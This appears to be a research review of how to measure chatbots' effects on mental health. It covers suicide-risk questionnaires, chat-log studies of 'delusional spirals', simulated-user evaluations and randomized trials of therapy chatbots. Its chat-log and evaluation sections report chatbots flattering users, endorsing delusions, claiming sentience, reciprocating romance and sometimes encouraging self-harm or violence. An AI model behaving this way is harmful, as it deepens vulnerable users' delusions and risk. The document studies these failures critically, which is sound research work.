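The ninth question covers thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself, so it groups together a passive wish to die, self-injury without suicidal intent, and active suicidal thoughts. It is scored by how many days the thoughts occurred, not by how dangerous they are. A man who has wished for years not to wake up scores 3, while a woman who made a suicide plan yesterday, after a good fortnight, may score 1 or even 0. *Decreased odds of depressive symptoms and suicidal ideation with higher education* describes the item's positive predictive value as low, meaning that many people who tick it turn out not to be suicidal on closer assessment.

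The Columbia scale separates these things. Its screening version has six yes-or-no questions about suicidal thoughts, intent and behaviour. *Usability, adherence and efficacy of coach-augmented dHealth cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia*, a pilot study with survivors of sexual assault in South Africa, used these questions only with people who scored above zero on the PHQ-9 item. This saves time, but anyone who answers "not at all" to the PHQ-9 item is never asked the better questions. The study also excluded people who reported specific intent or recent suicidal behaviour and referred them for help. That was right, but a chatbot trial with the same rule would produce no evidence about the people in most danger.

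A study of delusions should measure more than whether someone holds an odd belief, because plenty of healthy people do. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, note that clinically significant delusions stand out more by how firmly people hold them, how much they think about them and how much distress they cause. The Peters Delusions Inventory, a 21-item questionnaire, asks about each of these separately. People who are losing touch with reality often think they are fine, so a study should also ask a relative or friend. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm and found loss of insight in 22% of those that people wrote about themselves, but in 60% of those written about someone else. Some of this gap may reflect different cases, since people have to regain some insight before they report their own case.

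Whether a chatbot appears to help or harm people can depend on which outcome researchers measure. According to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, text-message crisis services staffed by people reduce short-term distress, but there is too little evidence to say whether they reduce suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Similarly, a chatbot might leave people calmer at the end of a chat without making them safer the following week.

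### Following the whole course

Transcripts cost little to collect and allow a measurement at every message. Researchers also score language in Reddit posts and clinical notes, and DelusionScore is a similar measure for simulated users. But the same sentence can come from someone calm or from someone who has been awake for two days. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) adds that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least.

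Most safety tests grade a single reply, or the last reply in a short scripted dialogue, whereas the people in reported cases seem to have deteriorated gradually over days or weeks. Multi-turn tests often stop after five turns, while conversations that become harmful can run to hundreds of exchanges. Someone can also get worse without the chatbot writing anything that a grader would fail. For example, they may talk to it later each night, sleep less, stop seeing friends and think about little else.

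Morrin and colleagues would assess the whole dialogue. An assessor would note when the first warning sign appears, whether the chatbot challenges a false belief, and whether it keeps doing so. Timing matters because one version of a chatbot may endorse a delusion after 8 turns and another only after 80. After each conversation, researchers would also ask the person how certain they are of the belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, how agitated they feel, and how much they want to continue. They would then track the person's sleep and behaviour and, with consent, link transcripts to health records.

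Suppose Grace and Hugo each suspect that strangers are sending them coded messages. Each rates their certainty from 0 to 100 after their evening chat with a chatbot.

| Day | Grace's certainty | Grace's sleep | Hugo's certainty | Hugo's sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 hours | 95 | 4 hours |
| 4 | 20 | 7 hours | 90 | 5 hours |
| 7 | 35 | 6 hours | 80 | 5 hours |
| 10 | 50 | 5 hours | 70 | 6 hours |
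| 14 | 60 | 4 hours | 60 | 7 hours |

Hugo and Grace both score 60 on day 14, and their last messages might look much alike. Averaging each person's scores is even more misleading, because Hugo's average is 79 and Grace's is 35, which makes him look like the one to worry about. The full course of scores shows that he is recovering, while she is getting worse and needs help soon.

The record has no comparison, so it doesn't show how the chatbot affected Hugo or Grace. Hugo may have restarted his medication on day 2, and Grace might have reached 90 without the chatbot. Morrin and colleagues propose supervised experiments that vary settings such as sycophancy. Their article is an argument rather than a study, and it relies on publicised cases and simulated conversations. Nobody yet knows what share of harm builds up gradually, and Morrin and colleagues accept that checks on single replies remain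 essential for immediate dangers.

### The Stanford chat logs

The most detailed record of such courses is in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study of the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067. Participants came through a survey about unintended harm from chatbots, through journalists, and through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions.

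After reading samples, the team drew up 28 codes, such as "the chatbot implies that it is sentient". A Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read every message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. A match required a score of 7 for most codes and 9 for the rest, including those about harm. To check the model, the researchers made 560 of these judgments themselves, with three raters for each. The model agreed with the majority 77.9% of the time, and most of its errors were false alarms. In the 280 checks on randomly chosen messages, the model found a match 49 times and the human majority 25 times, so the study's percentages are probably too high.

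Some codes were much more reliable than others. The model matched the human majority in 19 of 20 checks on whether the chatbot had implied that it was sentient. But the raters agreed with only 4 of the 13 messages that the model had labeled as giving the user or their ideas grand significance.

Averaged across participants, 65% of chatbot messages affirmed or encouraged the user, 37.5% attributed grand significance, 29% endorsed a delusion and 21% implied that the chatbot was sentient. About 15.5% of users' own messages showed delusional thinking. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and all expressed friendship or romantic interest. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within three messages.

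Two researchers checked every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. After suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the person's pain in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After violent messages, it encouraged the user in a third of cases and discouraged violence in 16.7%. One sentence in the paper gives 17% for encouragement, apparently confusing it with the figure for discouragement. These percentages describe very few people, since only three participants wrote more than four suicidal messages and only two wrote more than four violent ones. One of the 19 participants died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

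Chat logs selected because someone was harmed are good evidence of how harmful conversations can go. They show that chatbots sometimes endorsed delusions for months or failed people who said they wanted to die. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar users never came forward or how many had long conversations and stayed well.

They can't establish the cause either, since the study has no logs from equally heavy users who came to no harm. In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or to be sentient. That claim would be a strong candidate for a cause if it appeared in the logs of only 2 of 19 heavy users who stayed well, but it would not help explain who becomes deluded if it appeared in 18. Conversations also continued more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Moore and colleagues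 conclude that such themes "promoted" very long conversations, but someone already infatuated with a chatbot would both write more of these messages and stay longer, as their abstract allows.

Mehta and colleagues, an overlapping team, used the order of messages in the logs to get better evidence about causation. They found that a chatbot's delusional messages helped to predict the person's next message beyond what the person's own earlier messages predicted. A model with influence in both directions fitted the data much better than one in which only the person influenced the chatbot. People had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while its effect on them was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest accumulated influence was the chatbot's on itself. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion.

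This is better evidence than a simple correlation, but other explanations remain. Suppose a man hints at a new theory in a message too vague to be coded as delusional. The chatbot spells the theory out, and he then states it himself. The chatbot's message predicts his statement, but he may have been about to say it anyway. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that unobserved causes could distort their model's results, and that their labels describe what people wrote, not how firmly they believed it.

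Logs like these can also be used to test models. *DelusionEval* (2026) used transcripts from 18 users to build 677 conversation histories and examined how current models replied to them. The models still showed behaviours typical of delusional spirals, and newer ones were not consistently better. This kind of test helps compare model versions, but it doesn't measure whether a person gets better or worse, because no user received the replies.

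### Measuring exposure

Researchers also need to know each person's exposure to chatbots, but their records of it are often poor. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* had the length of use for only 64 of its 185 reports, and for only 5 of the 90 written about someone else. Surveys usually ask people to choose from a few categories. McBain and colleagues, for example, asked young people whether they used chatbots for advice daily, weekly, monthly or hardly ever, but did not ask which chatbots.

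Logs are more accurate but also have gaps. Moore and colleagues could not identify the model for nine of their 19 participants, and PDF files had no message times. Because users can edit a message or request another reply, ChatGPT exports a conversation as a branching tree, and the researchers had to choose one branch. They also left out messages that are hidden from users but can affect the replies. A log from one account may also miss a person's conversations on other accounts and apps.

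Even a perfect count of minutes would give little information about what was said. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, 54% of respondents reported that an AI had normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an ungrounded belief. The share was 44.1% among those without active suicidal thoughts and 90.5% among the 21 who had been psychiatric inpatients, but it was unrelated to how often people used AI for support. Chatbots may respond worse to people who are more ill, or those people may raise riskier subjects or remember the replies differently. In any of these cases, a study that measured only minutes could find no effect and miss a harmful kind of conversation.

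Two people who each spend an hour a day on the same app may also have quite different exposures because of their memory settings. With memory on, the chatbot can bring up a theory the user discussed last week without being prompted. Otherwise, the user has to introduce it again.

A chatbot can also change during a study. Morrin and colleagues describe a test in which OpenAI ran conversations of up to 40 turns about suicide and self-harm on two versions of GPT-5. The August 2025 version gave fewer acceptable replies as conversations grew longer, while the October version held steady. Someone who joined a three-month study that August could have used both without knowing it. Researchers should record the model version and date for every conversation, along with every change of settings.

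### Three traps

A person may write more about suicide because a chatbot makes it easier. In *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, one young person said that an AI was "almost easier to open up to, because you know it's not human". As a hypothetical example, 100 people in a group have suicidal thoughts in any month. Before they have a chatbot, 44 of them tell someone, and afterwards 70 type their thoughts into the app. Recorded suicidal thoughts rise by 59% even though nobody has got worse.

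The bias might also run the other way, with people disclosing less to a chatbot than to a doctor. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation. Willingness to disclose averaged 3.85 with a chatbot and 4.78 with a doctor face to face. Participants were imagining a medical chatbot, so the result may not apply to people typing to a familiar one at night. Either way, researchers should measure suicidal thoughts with the same questionnaire in both groups instead of comparing what one group types with what the other tells a doctor.

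Asking people about their symptoms can also change those symptoms. According to *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, talking to young people about suicide does not raise their risk of an attempt and may lower it. That should reassure ethics committees, but it makes a chatbot's effect harder to measure. Suppose that, without any calls from researchers, 10% of a control group and 7% of a chatbot group would reach a crisis. If a weekly call about suicidal thoughts helps people who have nobody else to talk to, the control group's rate might fall to 8% while the chatbot group's stays at 7%. The chatbot's measured benefit would then shrink from three percentage points to one, because the calls gave the control group some of the same help. Similarly, asking Grace every evening how certain she is of her belief might lead her to doubt it. Researchers can check for this effect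 by questioning a randomly chosen part of each group only at the end.

Clinicians may ask about chatbots only when they suspect a chatbot is involved. In *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI*, Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026) offer clinicians interview questions about why patients use AI, how attached they are to it and how it affects their beliefs and daily life. They advise fitting the depth of questioning to the patient's problem and the time available. Varying the depth this way is sensible in a busy clinic, but it produces misleading data.

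Clinical notes can show a false link between chatbot use and psychosis if clinicians ask some patients about chatbots more often than others. Suppose 30% of patients with new psychosis and 30% of patients with other conditions use chatbots. If clinicians ask 80% of the first group and 10% of the second, and everyone answers honestly, the notes will show chatbot use in 24% of the first group and 3% of the second. Patients don't reliably volunteer the information either. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 64% of chatbot users who were in therapy had not told their therapist. Clinicians could avoid the bias by asking every patient the same questions at intake, before anyone has settled on a diagnosis, but *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, found no validated questions for this purpose.

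## Tests with scripted and simulated users

Researchers can have an invented person go through the same period of distress with different chatbots, which is impossible with a real person. They write a persona, such as a man with a history of depression who thinks his sister is tired of hearing from him, and have the persona talk to a chatbot for many turns. They score the chatbot's replies, the persona's messages, or both. Then they change one thing, such as the model or its instructions, and start again from the same point.

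In a scripted test, researchers write the user's messages in advance, so every chatbot receives the same words. The script continues unchanged even if the chatbot's last reply would have persuaded a real person to ring his sister. In a simulated test, a second language model plays the user and reacts to what the chatbot writes. This user can change his mind, but after a few turns he is saying different things to each chatbot, so they are no longer being tested on the same messages. Replies also vary at random, so researchers need several runs to tell a real difference between chatbots from luck.

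Tests with scripted users and tests with simulated users both suit the version and reply questions, and neither puts a real user at risk. They are much less suited to the access and alternative questions, because testers would also have to simulate what would have happened without the chatbot, such as a conversation with the user's sister.

### Simulated users made from Reddit posts

In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) built their personas from real people's writing. In a Reddit archive from April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, they found 1,166 users with at least 100 posts in forums about paranoia, hearing voices, feeling unreal and similar experiences. The comparison users posted in forums on subjects such as cooking, home repairs and physics, and had never posted in the mental health forums. From each person's number of posts, vocabulary and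 topics, they estimated how likely that person was to belong to the first group. They then compared people within bands of similar likelihood, which left 18,596 comparison users.

To create a simulated user, the researchers gave GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, five of a person's old posts and told it to reply in that person's style. The simulated user then talked for 34 turns with GPT-5, Llama-8B or Qwen-8B. A classifier called DelusionScore rated each of the simulated user's messages from 0 to 1. The researchers had trained the classifier to tell posts in the first set of forums from posts in the second, so a score of 0.9 means that a message looks very much like a post from the first set.

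| Chatbot | Change in score per turn, delusion-related users | Change per turn, comparison users | Change per turn, delusion-related users, when the chatbot saw the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.021 | −0.013 | −0.019 |
| Llama-8B | +0.018 | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Qwen-8B | +0.020 | −0.012 | −0.017 |

The average score was about 0.74 for the delusion-related users and 0.37 for the others. The rise was steepest in conversations about whether reality is real.

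Shimgekar and colleagues conclude that conversations with AI can amplify delusion-related language. But both groups talked to AI, so the first two columns of figures compare two kinds of simulated users and don't show what would have happened without AI. No simulated user talked to a friend or wrote in a diary, and scores might have risen in those cases too. A language model that imitates someone preoccupied with unreality, and rereads its own messages before writing each new one, could drift further into the subject whatever replies it receives. The researchers acknowledge that this may have influenced the results. An easy check would be to have the same simulated users write all their messages with no replies, or with only a bland "go on" after each.

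The evidence for the rise is also weaker than it appears in the table. When the researchers repeated the analysis without matching, the slope for delusion-related users was +0.014 with Llama, +0.004 with Qwen and about zero (−0.001) with GPT-5. They describe the unmatched results as noisier, but they also report that matching kept all 1,166 of these users, so it is hard to see why it would change their slope so much.

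The last column allows a proper comparison of two chatbot policies. The personas were the same, but the chatbot's instructions now included the DelusionScore of the user's latest message and told it to respond accordingly. With this change, the personas' scores fell with all three chatbots. Two people read 100 of the conversations and judged whether delusion-related language was declining, and their answer matched the one expected from the policy in 88. One extra line of instructions therefore changed the course of these simulated conversations.

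### How far an imitation can stand in for a person

Whether the same line would help a real person depends on what the score measures and how closely the simulated users resemble real people. DelusionScore correctly classified 93% of new posts, but that test measured how well it could tell forums apart. Two annotators who judged 100 posts themselves agreed with the forum label 80% of the time. On 100 messages from conversations, the score agreed with human ratings 76% of the time.

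Some scores in the published examples, which the researchers paraphrased, look odd. "He got himself a fat paycheck" scores 0.45, higher than the 0.42 for a message about imagining another life that feels more real than this one. Several of the source forums also concern depersonalisation, in which people feel detached from themselves or their surroundings but usually know that this is only a feeling. Someone who writes every day that the world looks fake, and that they know it's a symptom, might get a high score without having a delusion.

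The simulated users picked up individual writing styles. Their word use correlated at 0.75 to 0.80 with the posts of the person they imitated, compared with 0.61 to 0.70 for a random person in the same band. But a match in writing style doesn't show how that person would react to being contradicted.

A simulated user is a language model, so it may be as sycophantic as the chatbot being tested. Language models tend to go along with whatever they have just read, whereas people with delusions hold on to them despite contrary evidence. These simulations therefore probably exaggerate how easily a chatbot can talk people into or out of a delusion.

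One of the published conversations looks like an example of this. A simulated user keeps imagining a café. The ordinary chatbot replies that the café's name feels inevitable, and by their 17th message the user describes it as a place they are slowly returning to. When the chatbot is given the score, it treats the café as a recurring thought, and the user agrees that it is fading. The user even says the thought is weaker than it was a few days ago, although no days have passed. The thought fades so easily that it probably wasn't a delusion.

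A simulated user also has no body or life outside the conversation. It can't lose sleep, stop taking medication or lose touch with friends, so it can't deteriorate in the ways that seem to matter most in the reported cases. Shimgekar and colleagues call their conversations controlled stress tests and make no clinical claims. The chatbot's replies in such a test deserve more trust than any apparent change in the user, because the chatbot did write those replies but no person got better or worse.

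### Replaying the same conversation

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) scored only the chatbot's replies. They created 30 personas from features of 40 reported cases and ran each in two versions. In one, the persona grew more distressed over 16 turns and finally mentioned suicide, self-harm or harming others. In the other, the distress was the same but the persona also had a delusion, such as believing that the chatbot was a god.

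When the persona was distressed but not delusional, all six models confirmed delusional content in under 6% of turns. When it was also delusional, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 still did so in under 5%, but Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. In the final, most dangerous phase of the conversation, OLMo-3-7B, one of the small models, pointed the persona towards help in 37.2% of turns without the delusion but only 8.3% with it. When the researchers asked the models to assess the persona's distress, they recognised it almost equally often in both forms, so the weaker models could identify the distress but didn't act on it.

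This study also compares two kinds of user, but that is the right comparison here because the study tests whether a delusion makes a chatbot respond worse to the same distress.

Aquilina and colleagues then tried different instructions on the four open models. Telling a model to assess the user's distress before replying made it less likely to enable harm, but mostly when the persona had no delusion. Only an instruction to check for delusional beliefs, combined with advice on how to respond, clearly reduced how often the models confirmed those beliefs. The check was unreliable, since OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of delusional turns.

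A simulated user reacts to every reply, so when researchers compare two sets of chatbot instructions, the conversations are no longer the same by the tenth turn. A good early reply may calm the simulated user and make every later reply easier. Developers would want to count that benefit only if real people would calm down in the same way. Researchers can avoid assuming that they would by giving each model the same fixed conversation and collecting only its next reply.

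*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested five models using one long role-played conversation. In September 2025, a researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, and talked to GPT-5.0 Instant for 116 turns. On 16 December 2025, the team gave the five models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, and then a test message, such as one saying that Lee's reflection was a malevolent being or that he wanted to stop his psychiatric medication. Human coders who did not know which model had written a reply rated it from 0 to 3 for risk, such as accepting the delusion or adding to it, and for safety, such as questioning the delusion or suggesting outside help.

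| Model and release date | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, November 2025 | 1.91 | 0.33 | No clear change |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, November 2025 | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose, safety fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, December 2025 | 0.12 | 2.35 | Risk fell slightly, safety rose |

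A short test would have missed much of the difference between the models. With no history, GPT-4o scored 0.77 for risk and GPT-5.2 scored 0.33. After 50 turns, GPT-4o scored 1.50 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.04. GPT-5.2 seems to have treated Lee's earlier messages as evidence that he was unwell, while GPT-4o treated them as true.

Reading the replies also revealed a failure that a checklist could miss. Gemini urged Lee to keep taking his mood stabilisers, which is sound advice, but the reason it gave was that they protected his ability to record glitches in the simulation. If Lee later decided that Gemini had misunderstood the simulation, he would have no reason left to take them.

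These results come from one invented user with one delusion, and in nearly every case from a single reply per message. The models also had to continue a conversation that their own replies might never have produced. A test that starts at turn 50 doesn't measure whether a model would have challenged Lee on the fifth turn.

*DelusionEval* reduces the first of these problems by replaying excerpts from 18 real users' conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a false belief, in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o when it was rerun on the same excerpts. This improvement of about 35 percentage points is still large, and it is a fairer estimate than the 71-point gap between GPT-5.4 and the original logs, where 86.2% of the tested replies showed such behaviours. The researchers had picked excerpts in which the chatbot behaved badly,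 so a fresh attempt would tend to look better even with no change of model. The rerun may also have lacked the original app's memory and hidden instructions.

In this study, when a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, adding another 350 earlier messages to the context raised the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. GPT-5.4 also showed more delusional behaviours as the history grew, whereas Nicholls and colleagues had found that GPT-5.2 became safer. The two results may be compatible. A model with no history has no evidence that Lee is ill, so the first few dozen messages help, but hundreds more may lead it to go along with Lee's delusions. In the study by Nicholls and colleagues, Claude's safety score fell from 2.79 after 50 turns to 2.47 after 116, which is weak evidence for this explanation.

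The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.5, tested in a paper from June 2026, and GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested in one from August. Their developers have since released newer models, and these scores may not apply to them. Researchers also usually test models through the interface meant for programmers, not the apps most people use, where hidden instructions and memory can change the replies. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the interface with the apps.

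### Replies to signs of suicide risk

Therapists can play the persona. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, recruited 43 American mental health professionals and trainees, most of whom had treated suicidal clients in the past year. In July 2025, these participants played five fictional clients, who disclosed seven risk factors (such as hopelessness, past self-injury or an earlier suicide attempt) one at a time. The order was random for each client, and the participants put each disclosure into their own words.

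After each reply, the therapist recorded whether the chatbot had named the risk, shown concern, encouraged the client to seek support, given a specific resource and invited them to keep talking. The team collected 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in April 2025.

The model often failed to name the risk that the client had just described, and its replies varied with the type of risk. It also became less likely to invite further conversation as the disclosures accumulated, which someone who has finally mentioned a suicide attempt may take as a rejection. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a briefing for the non-profit Partnership on AI, likewise argues that cutting off a conversation with someone in crisis may itself be harmful.

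However, every message in this experiment added a risk factor, so the number of disclosures and the length of the conversation rose together. The model might have issued fewer invitations by the seventh message just because the conversation was longer. Equally long conversations about something harmless, such as a house move, would have shown whether this was the case. Judd and colleagues also tested only one model, and they don't present their results as a benchmark.

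VERA-MH, from the mental health company Spring Health, automates the whole procedure (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, *VERA-MH*, 2026). One language model plays a user at some level of suicide risk, another judges the chatbot's replies, and the system combines the results into a rating. The judge considers whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and was open about the limits of AI.

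In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues at Spring Health checked an earlier version against the company's own clinicians. They generated 90 conversations from 10 user profiles, with GPT-4o, GPT-5.0 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview as the chatbots, and three clinicians rated each conversation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians agreed with each other at 0.77, and the automated judge agreed with their majority view at 0.81. Depending on which model served as judge, the judge identified 77% to 85% of the ratings that the clinicians classed as having high potential for harm. By far the most common serious failure was not asking whether the user was safe or having suicidal thoughts. Clinicians recorded this failure in 144 of their 270 ratings on that point.

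The judge did better than the simulated users. Clinicians gave the simulated users a median of 4 out of 5 for how realistic they were as people with mental health problems, but only 3 for how they communicated. Clinicians' ratings of the users' suicide risk matched the intended level 71.6% of the time, and when they didn't match, clinicians nearly always rated the risk lower than intended. A test meant to include people in immediate danger may therefore partly be testing milder cases.

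The researchers had also told each simulated user to disclose a little, a moderate amount or a lot. Clinicians recognised the intended level in only 36.5% of ratings, not much better than the one in three expected from guessing. This matters because a chatbot is most likely to miss the risk in someone who says little. Until simulated users can hold back convincingly, a good VERA-MH score is weaker evidence of how a chatbot responds to such people than of how it responds to those who speak openly.

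### From scores to people

A better score would be good evidence of less harm if someone had shown that users of higher-scoring models fare better, but none of the studies in this section followed any users. Aquilina and colleagues say that only a prospective study with clinical oversight could establish whether a pattern of replies worsens psychosis, and *DelusionEval* warns against treating a good score as proof of clinical safety.

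According to Nicholls and colleagues, the version of GPT-4o released in May 2024 already went along with delusions, but reports of affected users were rare until about a year later, after updates had made the model more sycophantic. We would expect this pattern if worse replies led to more harm. But press attention was growing over the same period, and Nicholls and colleagues can't say how much of the increase in reports came from more people being affected.

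To check whether the scores predict how users fare, researchers could randomly assign users to two versions with different scores and measure their symptoms weeks later with the same questionnaire. This would be more convincing than comparing the users of high-scoring and low-scoring models, because lonelier people may prefer a companion that never argues. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with many pairs of versions. If the score were worthless, the better-scoring version would still have the better-faring users in about half the pairs, but the chance of this happening in ten out of ten pairs would be only 1 in 1,024.

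Medicine has good reason to insist on this kind of evidence. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign, until a large trial found that two of the drugs increased deaths. A chatbot could fail in a similar way. Nicholls and colleagues found GPT-5.2's replies among the safest, but thought its long, numbered answers could seem distant and were unsure whether someone deep in a delusion would accept its redirection. If a man like Lee gets annoyed, closes the app and opens one that agrees with him, the safer replies may do him no good, and a test that examines only the replies can't detect this.

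## Trials of chatbots built for therapy

A randomized trial can measure something that tests with simulated users can't, which is whether real people fare better with a chatbot than without it. Researchers have run several such trials of therapeutic chatbots, and most of the headlines have been good. To judge them, a reader needs to know whom the researchers let in, what the control group got, how many people dropped out, what counted as an adverse event and how long the researchers followed everyone. (An adverse event is any setback to a participant's health during a trial, whatever its cause.)

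### Chatbots against a waiting list

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that a team at Dartmouth College trained on model therapy dialogues written by experts. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), the team enrolled 210 adults who reported marked symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating. The team randomly assigned 106 of them to get Therabot immediately and the other 104 to a waiting list, which gave them access after eight weeks. The first group received daily prompts to use Therabot for four weeks, then no prompts for another four.

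Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression. That figure measures change from the start of the trial, so it includes any improvement that would have happened anyway. After four weeks, scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire had fallen by 6.13 points among Therabot users and by 2.63 points among people on a waiting list for it. The average effect was therefore about 3.5 points, and over 40% of the users' improvement would probably have happened without Therabot. The team recruited through online adverts, and many people presumably responded during a bad spell that was going to pass.

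*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, April 2026) reports a larger trial. The researchers randomly assigned 995 Israeli university students to twelve weeks with a chatbot called Kai (336), twelve weeks of face-to-face group therapy (331) or a waiting list (328). Kai users' scores fell 2.15 points more than those of the waiting-list group on a 21-point anxiety scale, and 1.99 points more on the PHQ-9. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

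Kai also beat group therapy on anxiety, by 2.17 points. That is almost the same as its margin over the waiting list, because group therapy did no better than waiting at reducing anxiety (Dolan, 2026, *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*). In HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, Shoshani, who is also chief psychologist at the company behind Kai, suggests that weekly meetings may not have been enough during a long period of national stress. She says she would not describe AI as better than therapy.

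In the same interview, 57.9% of Kai users who started with clinical anxiety dropped below the clinical threshold, compared with 14.4% in group therapy and 9.8% on the waiting list. These percentages depend heavily on where the threshold is set. If it is 10, a student who goes from 10 to 9 counts as recovered, but one who goes from 20 to 11 does not. The average difference of about two points is a better guide to how much Kai helped a typical student.

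### Chatbots against a workbook and against ChatGPT

An active control gives the comparison group something to do. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) compared an app called Limbic Care with an active control, a digital workbook. Both taught the same exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the app. Of 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression, 322 got the app and 218 got the workbook for six weeks.

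People spent an average of 61 minutes with the app over the six weeks, against 16 minutes with the workbook. The workbook figure is a little low because a tenth of that group printed it out. Despite the extra time, PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.67 points with the app and 2.68 with the workbook, and anxiety fell at similar rates.

Most of the improvement in both groups may have come from regression to the mean, since sixteen minutes with a workbook seems unlikely to have done much for anyone's depression. McFadyen and colleagues think the materials did help, arguing that both groups improved by more than waiting-list groups usually do and that people who used their materials more improved faster. But Therabot's waiting list improved by 2.63 points in only four weeks without any materials, though its members may have started out more depressed, which would leave more room for scores to fall. People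 who are already recovering may also find it easier to get started on exercises, which could explain why those who used their materials more improved faster.

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared a therapy chatbot with both a general chatbot and no chatbot. They recruited 185 adults and analysed results from 147. For three weeks, 44 people had sessions with ChatMind, a chatbot that helps users find small steps towards a solution, 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 only filled in questionnaires. PHQ-9 depression scores fell 2.67 points more with ChatMind, and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT, than with questionnaires alone. Both differences were smaller than the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues give as the smallest change that matters to patients, and neither chatbot had a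 clear effect on anxiety or wellbeing.

Kuta and colleagues found no advantage for ChatMind, the specialised chatbot, over ChatGPT, but their trial was too small to show that the two were equally good. The difference was 0.19 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 in ChatGPT's.

*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (2025) reports a trial of two versions of Woebot, an older therapeutic chatbot. One version used a language model and the other followed fixed rules. The 160 adults joined during October 2023 and took part for two weeks each, 81 with the language model version and 79 with the rule-based one. Users were about equally satisfied with both. The researchers did not measure symptoms, so the trial can't show whether either version made anyone better or worse.

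| Chatbot | Control group | Length | Extra fall in PHQ-9 with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waiting list | 4 weeks | 3.5 points |
| ChatMind | Questionnaires only | 3 weeks | 2.7 points |
| Kai | Waiting list | 12 weeks | 2.0 points |
| Kai | Group therapy | 12 weeks | No significant difference |
| ChatMind | ChatGPT | 3 weeks | 0.2 points (not significant) |
| Limbic Care | Digital workbook | 6 weeks | None |

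The benefits are larger when the control group got nothing. Most of these comparisons also differ in the chatbot, the participants and the length of the trial, so the control group may not explain the whole difference. ChatMind is the clearest example, because the same 44 people appear much better off in one comparison and no better off in the other. Kai's result for anxiety is an exception, and it shows that a chatbot can outperform an active control as easily as a waiting list if the active control doesn't work.

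### Whether waiting lists exaggerate the benefit

Being on a waiting list may make people do worse than if they had been offered nothing. In pooled trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression, people on waiting lists did worse than people who got no treatment and were promised none. Someone who expects a chatbot in eight weeks may put off calling a doctor or starting to exercise. They also know they have had no treatment, which may affect how they fill in a questionnaire, just as people who have spent six hours with a new chatbot may want to report that it helped.

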